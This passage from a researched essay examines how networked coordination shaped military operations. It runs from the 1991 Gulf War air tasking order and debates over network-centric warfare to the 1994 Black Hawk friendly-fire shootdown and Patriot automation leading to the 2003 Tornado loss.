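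Rochlin and Demchak counted friendly fire as the cause of death for 9 of the 17 British soldiers killed in action and about 14 of the 79 Americans. They compared this with an average of five per cent in earlier American wars. They had to compile the American figures from news reports. The Pentagon later counted 35 friendly-fire deaths among 146 Americans killed in action, which raised the American share from 18 to 24 per cent. The British figure did not change. All nine British soldiers died when American A-10 attack aircraft fired on their armoured vehicles.

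These percentages exaggerate the difference from earlier wars because the Iraqis killed so few people. By the Pentagon's count, enemy action killed 111 Americans. If it had killed 665, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have been five per cent of the total. The nine British deaths still show a serious gap between allies, since the pilots and the soldiers belonged to forces that were supposed to be fighting together.

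### One tasking order for several air forces

Lieutenant General Charles Horner, who commanded the air campaign, relied on the air tasking order to coordinate the coalition's air forces. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Opens the Fight*, he compares it to a sheet of music that lets everyone sing the same song. On one raid, Saudi Tornados bombed a runway while US Air Force fighters escorted them and Navy aircraft jammed Iraqi radars.

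Each entry gave a mission number, call sign, type of aircraft, weapons, IFF codes, target and time. According to the U.S. Air Force survey, the order partly made up for the lack of a single coalition command, as American and Saudi forces kept parallel chains of command. Horner adopted the existing Saudi air-defence system, which needed a daily list of flights to work safely. American and Saudi officers prepared the list together.

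Otherwise, Horner had to persuade the allies. He disliked the low-level attacks in which the British were losing aircraft, but he suggested a multinational board on tactics rather than telling them to stop, and he believed they took the hint. When a French commander insisted that only French aircraft fly over French troops, Horner agreed, but by his own account French planes kept flying wherever they were most useful. Horner's recollections are favorable to him, though the commander of the French air units also praised his handling of the coalition.

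Equipment caused communication problems that tact could not solve. The United States would not give the Saudis its standard secure telephone, and the substitute it supplied worked only with others of the same type. NATO forces used a third model, so American commanders needed several telephones to reach all their allies. Saudi radios also lacked the rapid frequency changes that protected American radios, so calls between the two forces were open to jamming and eavesdropping.

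The American services also had trouble connecting with one another. No direct data link joined AWACS aircraft to all the services' air defences, so the radar picture travelled through the air headquarters in Riyadh, an Air Force reporting centre and a Marine operations centre before it reached the Navy's ships. On 20 February, five weeks into the war, the Riyadh headquarters could talk securely to all four AWACS aircraft at once and see the air picture from coast to coast. An officer there logged this as an "amazing event", but a minute later the headquarters lost the Navy's part of the picture.

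Getting the order to the aircraft carriers was harder still. The carriers had no terminals for the Air Force computer system that distributed it, partly because the European and Pacific versions used incompatible software and a carrier might serve in either region. At first, operators in Riyadh copied the order onto paper tape for a Navy communications van. The van sent it by satellite to Guam, where another system relayed it to the ships. The tapes did not fit the Navy's message formats, and eventually aircraft delivered printed copies to the carriers every day. These problems were especially hard on the airspace controllers aboard Aegis cruisers, ships like the Vincennes, whose crews needed to know which friendly aircraft to expect.

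The orders were also late. Planners had spent months on the first two days of the campaign, but Horner had stopped them from scripting the third because he wanted them to learn to react to events. They changed only 68 of 2,900 sorties on the second day, but 449 of 2,441 on the third. The order for the third day was due at six in the evening, and by ten the staff had finished only 30 to 40 per cent of it. Horner's deputy for operations sent it to the air units incomplete. Five days later, on 23 January, the Navy's commander complained to Horner that late orders were driving everyone to distraction.

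Many flights on the third day did not take place because tankers were missing or in the wrong place. The planners had been matching each tanker to particular aircraft on a tight schedule. They solved the problem by stationing tankers in general areas and planning about 250 tanker flights a day instead of 270 to 290, which left some tankers in reserve for emergencies.

Over the whole campaign, the planners changed 22,942 sorties, about one for every five of the 116,818 planned. Some changes responded to bad weather or new intelligence, and the survey's researchers could not tell how many had helped. Late changes could also do harm, as they did to two raids planned for 21 January. One group of aircraft was to attack near Tallil early that morning, and another near Baghdad, about 200 miles away, in the afternoon. The planners assigned the same aircraft to protect both raids from Iraqi air defences,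 which was impossible given the distance and the times.

They then worked through at least five versions of the master plan, and the final version gave both groups different targets from those in the tasking order. The 24 F-16s in the first group bombed a suspected chemical plant and an airfield that appeared in neither document, apparently because of a late entry in a change log. Only two of the eight F-111s in the second group dropped their bombs. Four turned back for lack of a tanker and two because of faulty equipment. The planners' log listed 40 F-16s as having attacked the F-111s' target, although according to the wing's reports, its 24 aircraft had gone elsewhere.

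Pilots had similar trouble receiving targets in flight. On 9 February, planners scheduled eight F-15E missions to take targets from JSTARS, a new radar aircraft that tracked vehicles on the ground. Three went as planned, two did not fly, and the crews of the other three could not link up with JSTARS as intended. The fighter wing and the radar operators also wrote coordinates differently, one in minutes and seconds and the other in decimal minutes. If a pilot gave a latitude ending in 49 minutes 37 seconds and an operator read it as 49.37 minutes, they would be discussing places about 460 metres apart, and the pilot could attack the wrong vehicles even if the data had been sent without error.

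Air and ground forces relied on another shared reference to coordinate, the fire support coordination line. Pilots had to coordinate closely with the ground commander when attacking short of this line and had more freedom beyond it. On 17 February, the air headquarters learned that an Army corps had moved its line three minutes earlier, and a Marine officer gave five minutes' notice of another change. When a line moved forward with little or no notice, pilots could still treat the ground beyond the old line as open for attack.

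Some commanders protected themselves by working around the order. Lieutenant General Royal Moore, who commanded Marine aircraft in the theatre, admitted that he had "kind of gamed" it. To have an aircraft available every few minutes, he entered far more flights than he expected to need and cancelled many of them. This gave the Marines back some flexibility but made the order a less reliable guide to which aircraft would fly. According to its publisher, *Managing "Command and Control" in the Persian Gulf War* (1996) reaches a still harsher judgement, that neither the planners nor Horner knew the details of what was happening in the air campaign.

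These failures also suggest that the network was not brittle, since the campaign continued at an average of about 2,700 planned sorties a day even though links broke repeatedly. Crews found other targets, planes carried paper orders to ships, and the coalition had enough flights to waste some. If the enemy had been able to exploit the gaps, the same errors might have done more harm than wasting time and fuel. The 1991 campaign doesn't show how much more, because Iraq rarely put the network under pressure.

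### The forecast

Rochlin and Demchak predicted that the United States would build a smaller, more advanced force for intervention abroad, and that this force could be sure of winning only with continued luck or "against smaller and smaller enemies". They expected success in Iraq to tempt politicians to treat larger countries as easy targets, while future opponents studied the war and prepared to attack supply lines and communications. This combination would become more dangerous if the United States kept spending on weapons without a matching increase in support.

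Potential opponents did study the war. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) describes it as a wake-up call for China, whose military encyclopedia included lessons about controlling the electromagnetic spectrum and supplying high-technology weapons. But China also set out to digitise and network its own forces. In 1991, Rochlin and Demchak expected advanced weapons to spread through arms sales, but they gave little thought to an opponent copying the network and so taking on some of its weaknesses.

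The prediction about smaller enemies has held up less well. The United States defeated Iraq's army again in 2003, when it was weaker than in 1991, which fits the forecast. The Taliban were far smaller and never came close to shutting down the American network, yet they regained power in Afghanistan in 2021. The outcome of a war depends on much more than an enemy's size and its ability to cut links, including local politics and how long each side is willing to fight.

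The forecast is also hard to test, because governments choose many of their wars. If American leaders avoid fighting strong states, the record will consist mostly of victories over weak ones, whether or not the force could have beaten a strong one. Rochlin and Demchak had better support for their claim that the 1991 war had not tested the network's resilience.

### *Trapped in the Net*

Rochlin extended the argument to civilian life in *Trapped in the Net* (1997), a book about computers in offices, financial markets, aviation and war. Four of its twelve chapters deal with the military. In a review with the same title, Joseph (1998) describes the book's main subject as how computers reshape organisations, more than how they directly affect individuals. Joseph found the book convincing but wanted to know why people who could see these dangers did so little about them.

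The 1991 paper was mostly about spare people, parts and units, but in the book Rochlin paid more attention to spare time. In *Little crashes lead to big crashes*, he told Leonard (1997) about getting an angry e-mail at noon because he had not answered one sent at nine. Faster communication had led the sender to expect a faster answer, which left Rochlin with less time. He called this "slack consumption". It does little harm in an office, but in a cockpit or on a warship a machine may respond to each human action so quickly that the operator falls behind events and cannot stop to think.

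Air traffic control was one of Rochlin's main examples. Controllers keep a mental map of the aircraft in their area, and if they lose it, they can hold planes on the ground or in the air while they rebuild it. Rochlin feared that automation would let planes fly closer together than any controller could follow, so that nobody could take over if the computers failed. Controllers might also lack practice, a danger he had raised in writing about the Vincennes. A missile battery's crew has even less chance to recover during an attack, because it cannot delay the incoming missiles.

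Rochlin added that the coalition had needed most of the advanced electronics and supply systems the American military had anywhere, so a second crisis would have stretched the military badly. He also argued that electronic networks had encouraged commanders to treat a whole battle as one thing they could manage from the centre. As a result, he wrote, "battlefield commanders now have less discretion than ever".

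An incident in the U.S. Air Force survey shows the temptation he had in mind. Early in the war, an Army officer saw an Iraqi convoy on a JSTARS display and took a printed image to Schwarzkopf's headquarters. Schwarzkopf happened to see it, telephoned Horner and ordered an attack. By the time the image reached Horner's staff, it was several hours old, and the JSTARS crew had already directed an attack on the convoy. But the episode also shows that commanders were far from controlling the battle in real time. Horner's planners worked with pencils and hand-drawn charts and followed some of the results on CNN. His claim about discretion fits what senior commanders wanted from the network better than what it could do in 1991.

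Rochlin recommended building in some inefficiency. "We should be sloppier," he told Leonard, meaning that designers should leave a buffer that gives people a chance to think. He pointed to the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, after which many manufacturers that had relied on just-in-time deliveries never reopened. The tanker planners had done much the same in January 1991, when they scheduled fewer flights than they could have and used the reserve to cover each day's mistakes.

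## Does connecting forces win battles? The debate from 1991 onwards

Rochlin and Demchak could not compare the 1991 coalition with a similar force that had a poorer network. Researchers have since found partial substitutes, including a long series of fighter exercises, a computer simulation of a tank battle and a database of 492 battles. None of these settles whether connecting forces wins battles, partly because the researchers were trying to explain different things.

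### The theory of network-centric warfare

William Perry, who had directed Pentagon research in the late 1970s, gave a more hopeful account of the war in *Foreign Affairs* in 1991. He gave much of the credit to support systems, such as sensors that found targets, equipment that suppressed air defences and guidance that steered bombs. He argued that these multiplied the effect of the weapons they served, and that the combination would help to deter future wars. On this reading, the force is a "system of systems", a set of separate systems whose value comes from working together. Perry's account resembles Rochlin and Demchak's, but lacks their warning about what happens if the links break. He had overseen programmes for several of these systems, so he was partly judging his own work.

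In 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, who worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, developed a general theory called network-centric warfare. They argued that armed forces should plan around the links between ships, aircraft and ground units instead of around each one separately. They borrowed Metcalfe's law, a rule from computing that a network's value grows roughly with the square of the number of its members. The law covers only the benefits of adding links, but the number of possible conflicts between weapons grows in much the same way, and each new link can spread mistakes as well as useful information.

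Garstka and a colleague, David Alberts, later set out the theory as a chain of cause and effect. Units with good communication links share more information, which improves its quality and gives them a common picture of the battle. That picture lets them coordinate with each other without waiting for orders and lets their commanders decide faster, which makes the force far more effective.

The chain can break at any step. The crew of the Vincennes quickly shared a mistaken report of an F-14, which made their common picture less accurate. Cebrowski and Garstka also expected networks to give junior commanders more freedom, while Rochlin expected senior officers to use the same links to direct junior commanders more closely.

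Supporters found examples in the next two wars. An article published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, credited American success in Afghanistan to the links between older aircraft and special forces on the ground, who could send the crews precise information. Garstka told AFCEA that the network had improved information sharing in Iraq in 2003 by a factor of 10 to 100. He admitted that friendly and enemy positions were on different networks, and that commanders had a much clearer view of their own side. These claims concern how much information moved and don't show how many battles would have gone differently without it. The United States was far stronger than either opponent anyway.

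### Fighters with and without Link 16

Exercises allow a cleaner comparison than wars do. In the mid-1990s, at Congress's request, the U.S. Air Force compared F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had the Link 16 data link. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, analysed the results in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005), by Daniel Gonzales and three colleagues.

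Pilots flew more than 12,000 sorties as part of their regular training. The mock battles ranged from two "Blue" F-15s against two "Red" aircraft to eight against sixteen. An AWACS radar aircraft directed every Blue formation, and the Red pilots had only voice radio in every battle. The table gives the number of Red aircraft "destroyed" for each Blue aircraft lost.

| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 | Improvement |
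|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 2.6 times |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 2.6 times |

By day, Blue pilots with only voice radio lost about 32 aircraft for every 100 Red aircraft they shot down, while those with Link 16 lost about 12.

Voice radio is a slow way to share aircraft positions. Only one person can speak on a channel at a time, and AWACS controllers can read out about three tracks in ten seconds. With four Blue fighters, four Red fighters and the AWACS itself, one full round of reports takes 30 seconds. A fighter flying at 250 metres per second covers 7.5 kilometres in that time, and each pilot has to turn the words into a mental map while listening for the next report. The Link 16 data link has 128 time slots per second, each big enough for one track, and pilots see the tracks on a cockpit display.

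Pilots told RAND that the display left them more time to make decisions. Under the usual tactics, half the fighters were wingmen, who guarded their leaders against threats from unknown directions. With the link, wingmen could attack too. Pilots could also get into a good position before their own radars found the target, or chase a Red aircraft towards colleagues waiting with their radars off.

RAND then tried to trace the theory's chain of cause and effect in a model of one four-against-four fight. It scored the quality of the pilots' information at 0.91 out of 1 with Link 16 and 0.40 without it. There is much less evidence for the later steps. RAND had no data on what the pilots knew or decided during the exercises, so it relied on formal interviews with two pilots and discussions with four more. It scored decisions at 1.0 with the link and 0.2 without, based on a judgement about which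 tactics each group had enough information to use.

RAND wrote that the case study had validated the theory's overall conclusions, but called the analysis "not fully conclusive because of lack of data". It was hardly an independent test of Garstka's theory, because he contributed to the project and monitored it for the Pentagon office that sponsored it. The model also scored a wrong identification as zero, the same as no identification. A wrong identification can be much worse than none, as it was on the Vincennes, and RAND acknowledged that the method should take more account of incorrect information.

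The kill ratios don't depend on the model, and the same large improvement by day and by night is hard to dismiss. But both groups had the same aircraft and an AWACS to direct them, so the exercise only compared good coordination with better coordination. To learn whether coordination matters more than weapon quality, the Air Force would also have needed a group with better aircraft and no data link.

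The Red side's capability stayed constant in training, which made the comparison fairer, but a real enemy would try to jam the link or deceive its users. A real air war would also involve missile batteries, allied aircraft and airliners, and RAND described its scenario as relatively simple. Each mock battle consisted of several sorties, so there were far fewer than 12,000 separate battles.

### Skill and weapons at 73 Easting

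Biddle wanted to explain why so few coalition soldiers died in 1991. By his count, a force of 795,000 lost 240, or fewer than one in 3,000. That death rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, itself a famously one-sided victory. The best forecast published before the Gulf War was too high by a factor of three, and most by a factor of more than ten.

Biddle first tried to rule out simpler explanations. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign, so bombing alone could not explain the result. By his most cautious estimate, at least 600 of them fought back, more than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944. Better American tanks could not explain the result either. Two Marine divisions with mostly 1960s tanks lost fewer tanks than the Army did, although the Marines also had modern aircraft overhead.

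Much of his case rests on the Battle of 73 Easting, fought on 26 February 1991 and named after a line on the map. An American armoured cavalry regiment was advancing through a sandstorm to find the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. At about four in the afternoon, one of its units, with 9 M1 tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles, met the main Iraqi position and attacked at once. In about 40 minutes it hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. The Iraqis fought back. American crews heard small-arms fire hitting their vehicles, and the Iraqis counterattacked after dark. By the end, the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles. The Americans had lost one Bradley and one soldier to Iraqi fire, and a second vehicle, apparently to friendly fire.

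The US Army and two research organisations had reconstructed the battle in enough detail that analysts could change one feature and rerun it on a computer. Biddle concentrated on two Iraqi mistakes: the troops had prepared their positions badly, and the main defence had too little warning of the attack. When he gave the Americans less advanced equipment but kept the gap in skill, their losses rose about tenfold. He also concluded that without Iraqi mistakes, coalition casualties would probably have reached or exceeded prewar forecasts, even with the newest American weapons. In his account, skill and technology multiplied each other's effects, because mistakes were much more damaging against new weapons than they would have been against older ones.

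The simulation Biddle used assumes that soldiers perform as well as Americans unless the user adds a mistake, so his error-free Iraqis were in effect American crews in Iraqi tanks. The simulation shows what very skilled defenders might have achieved, but a real Iraqi brigade could not have reached that standard by correcting two mistakes. Biddle accepted this and argued that partial improvement would have helped the defenders little.

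Four critics responded in 1997, and Biddle (1997) answered them at length in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*. One of them, Daryl Press, thought that either better skill or better technology alone would have been enough. At Burqan, US Marines with older equipment beat off a large Iraqi counterattack without loss, and Press took this as evidence that skill was enough. At Wadi al-Batin, American M1 tanks won at short range, and Press thought their armour would have protected them even against a skilled enemy.

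Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were mainly defending, which normally results in fewer deaths than attacking prepared positions. He also denied that Wadi al-Batin showed anything about skilled defenders. At least 76 Iraqi tanks there, firing from stationary positions at point-blank range, scored only 4 to 11 hits in total, though they still knocked out four M1s.

Biddle also objected that Press had changed the question from why losses were so extraordinarily low to why the war was one-sided. He was right, but Press's question matters too. At 73 Easting the Americans lost one or two vehicles and the Iraqis lost 113. Ten times the American losses would still have been only 10 or 20 vehicles. On Biddle's own figures, then, American forces with older weapons might have suffered higher losses but still won easily by most standards.

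Thomas Keaney, another critic, gave more weight to air power. The number of surviving tanks counts against that view, but as well as destroying tanks, bombing damaged Iraq's command network, so the surviving crews may have had less warning and less help from other units.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts came closest to the network theory. They attributed the coalition's low losses to its "situation awareness", roughly its better grasp of where everyone was and what was about to happen. Biddle rejected this explanation too. The battle of 73 Easting only partly supports it. The Americans could see more than the Iraqis, but the regiment had gone forward to find the enemy and discovered the main position by running into it. Its advantage probably came more from the thermal sights on its own tanks than from information from elsewhere.

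But skill and coordination are hard to separate. Biddle's list of Iraqi failings included an inability to coordinate different arms, such as tanks and artillery, and poor warning is partly a failure of communication between units. His evidence counts against the idea that better equipment, including better network equipment, wins battles on its own, but not against coordination, which makes up much of what he calls skill.

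### Who should command a coalition

Biddle's main example was a single American regiment, but Cappella Zielinski and Grauer (2022), in *Practice Makes Perfect for Battlefield Coalitions*, examined 492 major battles in 62 wars between states from 1900 to 2003. Coalitions whose members fought side by side won almost 54 per cent of their battles, while armies fighting alone won 45 per cent. American participation seems to account for much of the gap, since coalitions did about as well as armies fighting alone when battles involving American forces are excluded.

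Experience of fighting together made a bigger difference. Coalitions won nearly 60 per cent of their battles if at least two partners had done so recently, usually within the past 25 years, and only 40 per cent otherwise. This fits the idea that partners need habits of working together that they cannot get by buying compatible radios.

However, this is a simple comparison of winning percentages, and coalitions do not gain experience at random. Partners who lose their first battle may surrender or fall out, so those who fight together again will include more of the successful ones. Experience also made no such difference for coalitions that included American forces or consisted only of democracies. These coalitions won more often than they lost anyway, but they are also the ones that most resemble NATO.

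In an earlier study of command, *Organizing for performance*, Cappella Zielinski and Grauer (2020) argued that the best command structure depends on how much each coalition partner contributes. The structure should use everyone's troops efficiently while stopping partners from leaving the fighting to others. They found support in British and French operations during the First World War and Axis operations during the Second. Close study of a few campaigns can show how a command arrangement helped or hurt, but not how often the pattern holds across the hundreds of other battles in their data.

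Morey (2018), in *Successful Military Coalitions*, reached a simpler conclusion from wars since 1816. He found that coalitions were more successful when their members gave up more control over their forces. Some countries only let a coalition commander set tasks for their troops, but others also let the commander break up and regroup their units. The findings may differ partly because Morey studied whole wars, while Cappella Zielinski and Grauer studied battles.

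The First World War offers examples for both sides. In September 1914 the French commander, Joseph Joffre, believed he could direct all the allied troops in France. The British commander, Sir John French, had orders from London never to serve under an allied general. Their dispute delayed the counter-offensive on the Marne and gave the Germans more time to prepare their lines. Sir John put himself under Joffre's command for the battle, then took back full control of his army.

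In October they settled on a split command. Near Ypres, British and French units were so mixed up that neither side could issue an order without the other's approval. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer credit this arrangement with helping the allies fight together effectively. In the spring of 1918, a German offensive nearly broke the allied line while each army was looking after itself. The allies then gave overall direction to the French general Ferdinand Foch, who coordinated the attacks that ended the war. Morey presents this as a success for unified command, though he adds that hundreds of thousands of Americans were arriving at the same time.

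The 1918 case also shows why the statistics are hard to interpret. If allies accept a joint commander only when they are close to defeat, central command will look less effective than it is. Allies that trust each other may share command more readily and fight better together for other reasons, which would make central command look more effective than it is.

### When information systems help

The political scientist Jon Lindsay, who served in the US Navy, asked why information systems help some units and mislead others. In *Information Technology and Military Power*, he argues that the result depends on how well the system fits the problem. Grossman's *Book Review* explains that Lindsay names each combination of problem and system. Problems are either constrained, with clear limits, or ambiguous and changing. Systems are either institutionalised, with common rules and central control, or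 organic, built and altered by users to suit themselves.

| | Institutionalised system | Organic system |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained problem** | Managed practice: works best | Problematic practice: local fixes get in the way of a shared solution |
| **Unconstrained problem** | Insulated practice: rigid rules no longer fit events | Adaptive practice: works, but is hard to copy elsewhere |

Lindsay's example of managed practice is the Royal Air Force in the Battle of Britain in 1940. It had one clear job, to defend an island against bombers, and it centrally processed reports from radar and about 1,000 observation posts. Fifty years later, fighter pilots in the US National Guard and programmers at the Georgia Institute of Technology took a more organic approach when they wrote FalconView, a mapping program for planning flights on ordinary personal computers. Pilots liked it because it was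 easy to use and they could ask for the features they needed, but the project repeatedly clashed with the military bureaucracy.

In Lindsay's view, success does not last, because the enemy adapts. An enemy facing a well-run central system has a reason to do something its designers did not expect. Users then improvise, their local fixes multiply, and headquarters eventually imposes a standard system again. Better technology does not end this cycle. Lindsay writes that technologies meant to reduce uncertainty "become new sources of it".

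The theory helps explain some of the other evidence. The Link 16 exercises set pilots a constrained problem, with known sides, a few aircraft and one kind of fight, so a standard system should have worked well. The standard displays and procedures on the Vincennes suited the crowded Gulf less well. But these labels are easier to apply after a success or failure than before one. Grossman also points out that a force's own system can change the enemy's behaviour, so cause and effect run in both directions. Three of Lindsay's four cases are almost entirely American, and another reviewer wanted him to compare coalition partners facing the same conditions.

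### Three claims about coordination

Advocates of connecting forces, including those behind the Pentagon's current networking programmes, often treat three different claims as one: that a force needs coordination, that coordination matters more than good weapons, and that more coordination is always better.

The evidence supports the view that a force needs some coordination. Even Biddle's work supports this, since the Iraqis at 73 Easting had hundreds of willing soldiers and plenty of tanks but could not get them to work together. How much coordination a force needs depends on the enemy and the task. A badly coordinated army may still beat a weak opponent, and a coalition that divides the battlefield between its members needs less coordination than one that mixes their units.

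Nobody has shown that coordination matters more than weapon quality. The Link 16 exercises varied the link but not the aircraft, and Biddle's simulations varied weapons and skill but not the network itself. There may be no general answer, because if these factors multiply each other, the value of each depends on how much of the others a force already has. A fighter pilot gains little from seeing a distant target on a data link if none of the aircraft's missiles can reach it, and a longer-ranged missile is of little use if the pilot cannot tell whether the distant aircraft is friendly.

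The claim that more coordination is always better has the least support. Morey's results favour tighter command in coalitions, but a force can have a joint commander without sharing a lot of data, or share a lot of data without a joint commander. Lindsay's cases and the split command at Ypres suggest that the way forces are coordinated has to fit the task and the partners. Tighter links also create a weakness that appears only when they fail. RAND's figures don't measure this weakness, because they compare pilots who had Link 16 with pilots who did not. To measure it, the Air Force would need results from a third group, who trained with the link until they relied on it and then lost it during a fight.

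## Friendly aircraft shot down over Iraq, 1994 and 2003

Two sets of accidents over Iraq show what can happen when units rely on links that turn out to be missing. In April 1994 two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters taking part in the same operation. In March and April 2003 Patriot crews shot down a British and an American aircraft, and an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery. People identified the targets and decided to fire in 1994, but computers did much of the identifying in 2003, and in one case a battery fired when the officer in charge had only meant it to get ready. Comparing the two years helps show which mistakes came from automation and which can happen without it.

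### Two helicopters in the no-fly zone

After the Gulf War, the United States and 12 other countries protected the Kurds of northern Iraq in an operation called Provide Comfort. They barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel, and the crew of an AWACS radar plane over Turkey watched the zone. By April 1994 the operation had run for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 flying hours without a major accident.

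On 14 April 1994, two F-15 fighters entered the zone to check it for hostile aircraft. Under the rules, no other coalition aircraft should have entered before them, but two Black Hawk helicopters were already there, carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. The F-15 pilots found two slow contacts on radar and got no lasting friendly reply to their IFF queries. They flew past to look at the helicopters and mistook them for Iraqi Hinds, which are Soviet-built attack helicopters. Each pilot fired one missile, and all 26 people on board the Black Hawks died.

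The General Accounting Office, which investigated for Congress, interviewed more than 160 people about the shootdown and the military inquiries that followed. Its report, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), describes several safeguards that should have prevented the shootdown.

One was the daily air tasking order. It gave flying times for other aircraft, but planners wrote "as required" for the Black Hawks because their schedules were uncertain. The F-15 pilots could not tell from the order that helicopters would be in the zone when they arrived. The helicopter crews were also on a different radio frequency, so they never heard the fighter pilots describing them to the AWACS.

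IFF should have revealed the mistake. The operation used two codes for Mode 1, the simplest kind of reply: one outside the zone and one inside it. The Black Hawk pilots kept the outside code after crossing into Iraq. Other helicopter pilots told GAO that they routinely did the same and that nobody had corrected them. The general who led the Air Force's inquiry concluded that the wrong code had kept the F-15s from getting a Mode 1 reply, but Air Force analysts later disagreed, and GAO agreed with the analysts. With the settings the lead pilot described, two of his attempts should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever its code. The AWACS was receiving replies in both modes from the helicopters at the time.

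The fighter pilots had also planned to rely on Modes 1 and 4, although the operation's airspace control order named Modes 2 and 4 as the main means of identification. The helicopters' Mode 2 codes were correct. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot reported a positive Mode 4 reply. He later testified that it had lasted only a second and that he had attributed it to a fault. Neither the Air Force nor GAO could explain why the F-15s received no further reply.

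Unlike the fighter pilots, the AWACS crew knew that the Black Hawks had left the town of Zakhu and headed east into the zone. The crew's equipment had also picked up friendly replies for several minutes. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown contacts, but no controller told them about the helicopters. By the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the AWACS screens for the crew to tell them apart.

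The Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS, represented the air commander and had the authority to stop an engagement. He heard that the F-15 pilots were going in for a visual check, but he was considering a possible Iraqi trap and did not expect them to fire so soon. The pilots were required to report unidentified aircraft to him but had not done so.

The pilots therefore had to identify the helicopters by sight alone. The lead pilot looked at them for three or four seconds and his wingman for two or three. The Black Hawks carried fuel tanks where a Hind carries weapons. When the lead pilot asked for confirmation, the wingman answered "Tally two". He later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters. The Air Force's inquiry concluded that the lead pilot had reasonably taken this as agreement that they were Hinds. A military judge who reviewed the case thought it more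 likely that the lead pilot had announced the attack before the wingman answered, in which case the misunderstanding made no difference.

The F-15 pilots had time to ask more questions. The helicopters were flying away from the Kurdish security zone and threatened nobody. According to the officer directing the day's mission, the F-15s could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and come back before the helicopters reached the 36th parallel. The task force's commander suspected that the pilots had hurried because of rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had scored the operation's only aerial victory and had two aircraft due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later.

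### Practical drift

Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organisations, asked how so many safeguards could fail on one day when nobody had decided to abandon them. His answer, in *Friendly Fire* (2000), was practical drift, in which local habits slowly depart from the rules that coordinate separate units. Planners write those rules for the worst case, when each unit's actions affect all the others. On most days the units hardly meet, and crews find some of the rules awkward or pointless. They adopt habits that suit their own work, nothing goes wrong, and newcomers learn the habits as the normal way to do the job. Each unit still assumes that the others follow the original rules, so the habits become dangerous on the rare day when the units suddenly depend on one another.

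| Written arrangement | What happened in April 1994 | What other people expected |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters search the zone first | The Black Hawks went in before them | The F-15 pilots expected no friendly aircraft ahead of them |
| The tasking order lists the day's flights | The helicopters' entry had no times | The F-15 pilots treated the order as a guide to who was flying |
| Crews change their Mode 1 code at the border | Helicopter crews kept the outside code | The F-15 pilots queried with the inside code |
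| Pilots report unknown aircraft to the airborne commander | The pilots spoke only to a controller | The airborne commander expected them to ask before firing |

Perrow treated tight coupling mainly as a fixed property of a technology, but Snook shows that it can change over time. The same helicopters and fighters were loosely coupled for three years and then tightly coupled for a few minutes. A long safe record can therefore be misleading, because the units may simply have seldom needed the rules they had stopped following.

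The evidence for drift is uneven. The helicopter crews' codes are the clearest case of a local habit replacing a rule, but if GAO was right about the F-15s' equipment, that habit should not have prevented a reply. The fighter pilots' failure to report fits the theory less well. A week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an AWACS order to break off an interception, and the director of operations had then told the F-15 detachment that the airborne commander had final authority. Officials who spoke to GAO blamed poor discipline, which is different from gradually forgetting a rule.

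Drift is also easy to find after an accident. An Air Force official counted more than 130 mistakes in the shootdown, but investigators who studied an uneventful day as closely would probably find many departures from the rules too. To show that drift causes accidents, researchers would need to compare operations where habits drifted with similar ones where they did not.

### How Patriot crews came to rely on automatic mode

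Daily practice with Patriot also departed from written guidance, but with the Army's approval. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each shot, but in automatic mode the battery fires unless somebody stops it. The automatic logic came from Safeguard, which the Army had built to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where its radar also detects friendly jets and other air traffic.

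During Patriot's development, Hawley and colleagues found that its automatic logic was "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to work through every step of an engagement, so in 1991 crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds. Hawley heard several accounts of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew hit one, and the Army left the war confident in the system.

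Hawley warned in an unpublished 1992 paper about how people behave when they supervise automated air defences. The Army instead gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that by 2002 the Army's official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. The crew of a Patriot battery were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. Their missile hit the Tornado and killed its pilot and navigator.

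The Patriot crew had followed their rules, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry. One of the eight contributory factors the inquiry listed was the description of an anti-radiation missile in Patriot's software. The description was written to cover many types from around the world, and was so broad that a jet descending towards its airfield could match it. The inquiry thought the Army should have narrowed it to the missiles Iraq was known to have.

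An IFF reply would still have saved the Tornado. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some power failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the IFF before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but it worked only if the crew knew about the failure.

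The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the battery reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also judged that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

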